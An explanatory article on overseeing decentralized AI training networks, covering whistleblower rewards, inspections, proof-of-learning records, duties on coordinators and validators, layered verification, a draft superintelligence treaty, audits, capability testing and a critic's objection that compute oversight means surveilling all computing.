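AI employees who speak up can lose a lot. In 2024, the OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo risked nearly $2 million in equity by refusing to sign a lifelong agreement not to disparage the company. Sayidali, Ganz and Koch (2026), in *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try*, explain that ordinary whistleblower laws protect people who report illegal acts, but many of the risks that worry AI employees are not illegal. As of August 2026, federal protections designed for AI had only been proposed. California's SB 53 includes whistleblower protections,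 but late amendments narrowed them, according to Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*. The law's protections cover employees whose work involves assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents.

This gap matters less for hidden runs than for general safety concerns, because hiding a run from a regulator that requires a report is already illegal. Rewards may be a bigger problem. The US securities regulator pays informants 10 to 30% of the penalties it collects in large cases. At that rate, SB 53's maximum fine of $1 million would bring an informant at most $300,000, far less than Kokotajlo stood to lose. Contributors to an open network have less to lose, but they may know nothing about the run beyond their own machine. Rewards can also encourage false reports, which waste innocent companies' time and may expose their trade secrets.

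Inspectors could follow up such leads. Data center inspections need no new technology, but they require legal access and many trained people, and they show only what is happening that day. They suit a company with a few large sites. A team that visited one site every working day would need more than 11 years to reach every participant in an open network of 2,900.

Inspectors could learn more from a record of the training. In a method called proof-of-learning, the developer regularly saves the weights and notes which data it used, so that an inspector can rerun selected parts of the training and compare the results. The method resembles Verde's dispute process. It still needs research before it could work for the largest models. For open networks that already save checkpoints and log each round, keeping such records might be easier than admitting inspectors.

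### Duties within a network

Today's open networks depend on a few central parties, and a law could give each of them duties. It could require the coordinator to announce the planned compute, log who contributed in each round, test the model at intervals and be able to stop accepting updates. Validators, which already measure the loss, could also run standard tests for dangerous abilities. The law could require companies that store the updates or publish the weights to keep records and check that the coordinator has completed the tests. EU law already gives many coordinators duties as providers, but it does not give validators such duties.

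Keeping records of training updates need not cost much. Training Covenant-72B took roughly 5,500 rounds, each with about 17 updates of 2 gigabytes. Storing all of these updates, about 190 terabytes, would cost a few thousand dollars a month, compared with about $1 million for the chips. If someone later found a backdoor, investigators could replay the updates and perhaps find out who had planted it.

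Such duties would not address hidden runs. They would also give developers a reason to remove the coordinator or move to a country with looser rules, and if a website refused to publish the weights, they could be shared over file-sharing networks instead. Some of the burden would fall on hobbyists unless the duties began at a high compute threshold. A threshold of 10^24 FLOP, for example, would have exempted every open pretraining run with a known compute total.

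### Combining several layers

Because every measure has gaps, some proposals combine several. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes six largely independent ways for countries to check that others are following shared rules. One uses security features built into chips, two use separate monitoring devices attached to the chips, and three rely on people, for example through whistleblower programs. If each had a 50% chance of missing a violation, and their failures were fully independent, the chance of all six missing it would be 1 in 64.

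Baker and colleagues designed this for projects that use thousands of high-end chips. In a network of small owners, inspectors might be unable to attach devices, and most participants might know nothing worth reporting. If only two layers worked, the chance of missing a violation would rise to one in four. Some of the technology doesn't exist yet or hasn't been rigorously tested, and Baker and colleagues warn that governments could abuse it to concentrate power.

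Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) go further in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. Their draft treaty, led by the United States and China, would ban training any model with more than 10^24 FLOP. Developers would have to declare runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP and allow monitoring. Owners would have to register any cluster with more computing power than 16 H100s.

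Sixteen H100s running at 34% of full speed would need almost six years to reach 10^24 FLOP. Sixty such clusters working together could do it in about five weeks, if distance did not reduce their efficiency. The treaty therefore needs to catch both unregistered large clusters and owners who combine small ones.

Both open runs of 2026 with known compute totals would have been within the treaty's training limit but subject to monitoring. A Covenant-72B participant's eight B200s are about as fast as 18 H100s, just enough to require registration. A gaming card of the kind used in Pluralis-8B is about a sixth as fast as one H100, so inspectors would have to show that scattered cards formed a single cluster. The treaty would also ban research that threatened its own verification, which could include work on decentralized training. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the political will for such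 an agreement does not exist.

### Rules that rely less on compute

Governments can also regulate named companies, whatever hardware they use. In December 2026, Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the month. An auditor with access to a company's accounts and staff can ask about all its sites at once, so spreading a training run across states or countries makes little difference.

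These commitments are voluntary. Some senators have discussed a legal duty of care, under which the commerce secretary could ask developers to prove that they are taking reasonable steps to prevent harm, according to Reuters' *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026). Either approach could miss a new developer that nobody has thought to include. Auditing also favors large companies, which can afford it more easily.

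Capability testing examines what a model can do, such as help with cyberattacks or biological weapons. Britain's AI Security Institute tests models before release by agreement with their developers. Testing can identify dangerous models that fall below compute thresholds. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* lists several ways to stay below a threshold without splitting up a run, such as training a small model on a larger one's output, enlarging a model after its initial training, or letting it compute for longer when people use it.

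An open network's models could be easier to test than a private laboratory's, because outsiders can often download the checkpoints. The network's validators could also report the loss on a standard text throughout training, which would help with the loss-based limits that leading developers have discussed. But testers may find a danger only after every contributor has a copy of the model, and they can miss an ability that appears only after someone trains the model further.

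The remaining approach is to prepare society for models that anyone can get. Software makers can fix flaws before attackers find them, companies that synthesize DNA can screen orders for dangerous sequences, and hospitals can plan for cyberattacks. These steps help no matter who trained a model. But they are slow, their cost falls on people who had no part in creating the risk, and defenders may never catch up with some threats.

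### What reaches a network that has signed nothing?

If an anonymous group starts a network, removes every central server and ignores all laws and agreements, oversight measures can affect it only through someone outside the group.

| Measure | Whose cooperation it needs | Effect on the network |
|---|---|---|
| Export controls | chip sellers and customs officers | fewer participants in restricted countries |
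| Location checks | chip makers and owners | none, if the chips are where they should be |
| On-chip licensing | chip makers and licensing authorities | could stop newer chips, if authorities can identify them |
| Customer checks | cloud providers | could remove participants who rent their machines |
| Company agreements and duties on coordinators | the companies or coordinators | none |
| Capability tests | anyone with a copy of the model | a warning, probably too late to recall it |
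| Preparing society | likely targets and suppliers | less harm from the finished model |

Export controls and customer checks could slow down a decentralized training network, and preparation could limit the damage, but no measure available today could reliably stop one. On-chip licensing might, but not before the 2030s. A network that trains a large model still needs thousands of good chips and a way to pay for them, so for now chip sellers, cloud companies and funders are the most promising places to intervene.

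### Does overseeing compute mean overseeing all computing?

Milton Mueller, who studies internet governance at the Georgia Institute of Technology, objects to the whole approach. In *It's just distributed computing* (2025), he argues that what people call AI is a set of applications of networked computing, built from the same chips, data, software and connections as everything else online. A government would therefore have to control distributed computing in general to govern AI through compute. On this view, the burden would be far greater than if it fell only on a few AI companies.

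Supporters of compute oversight had partly answered this before he wrote. Sastry and colleagues recommended leaving small-scale computing alone, and Heim and colleagues limited their proposals to providers of large-scale AI infrastructure and customers who spend tens of millions of dollars or more. A chip that costs tens of thousands of dollars and needs industrial cooling is easy to distinguish from a laptop. Governments also regulate large quantities of other ordinary goods, such as fertilizer that can be used to make explosives, without regulating every gardener who buys some.

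This reply works as long as dangerous training needs industrial hardware. A network like Pluralis-8B's would need about 130,000 machines with a graphics card to complete a run of 10^26 FLOP in 100 days, and gamers own tens of millions of such cards. To find those machines, a government would have to monitor private computers on a scale that Mueller is right to fear. It could instead accept that it will miss some such networks, which poses little risk while they are far behind the leading companies. If better algorithms made much smaller runs dangerous, missing these networks would be harder to justify, but finding them would also require more intrusive monitoring.
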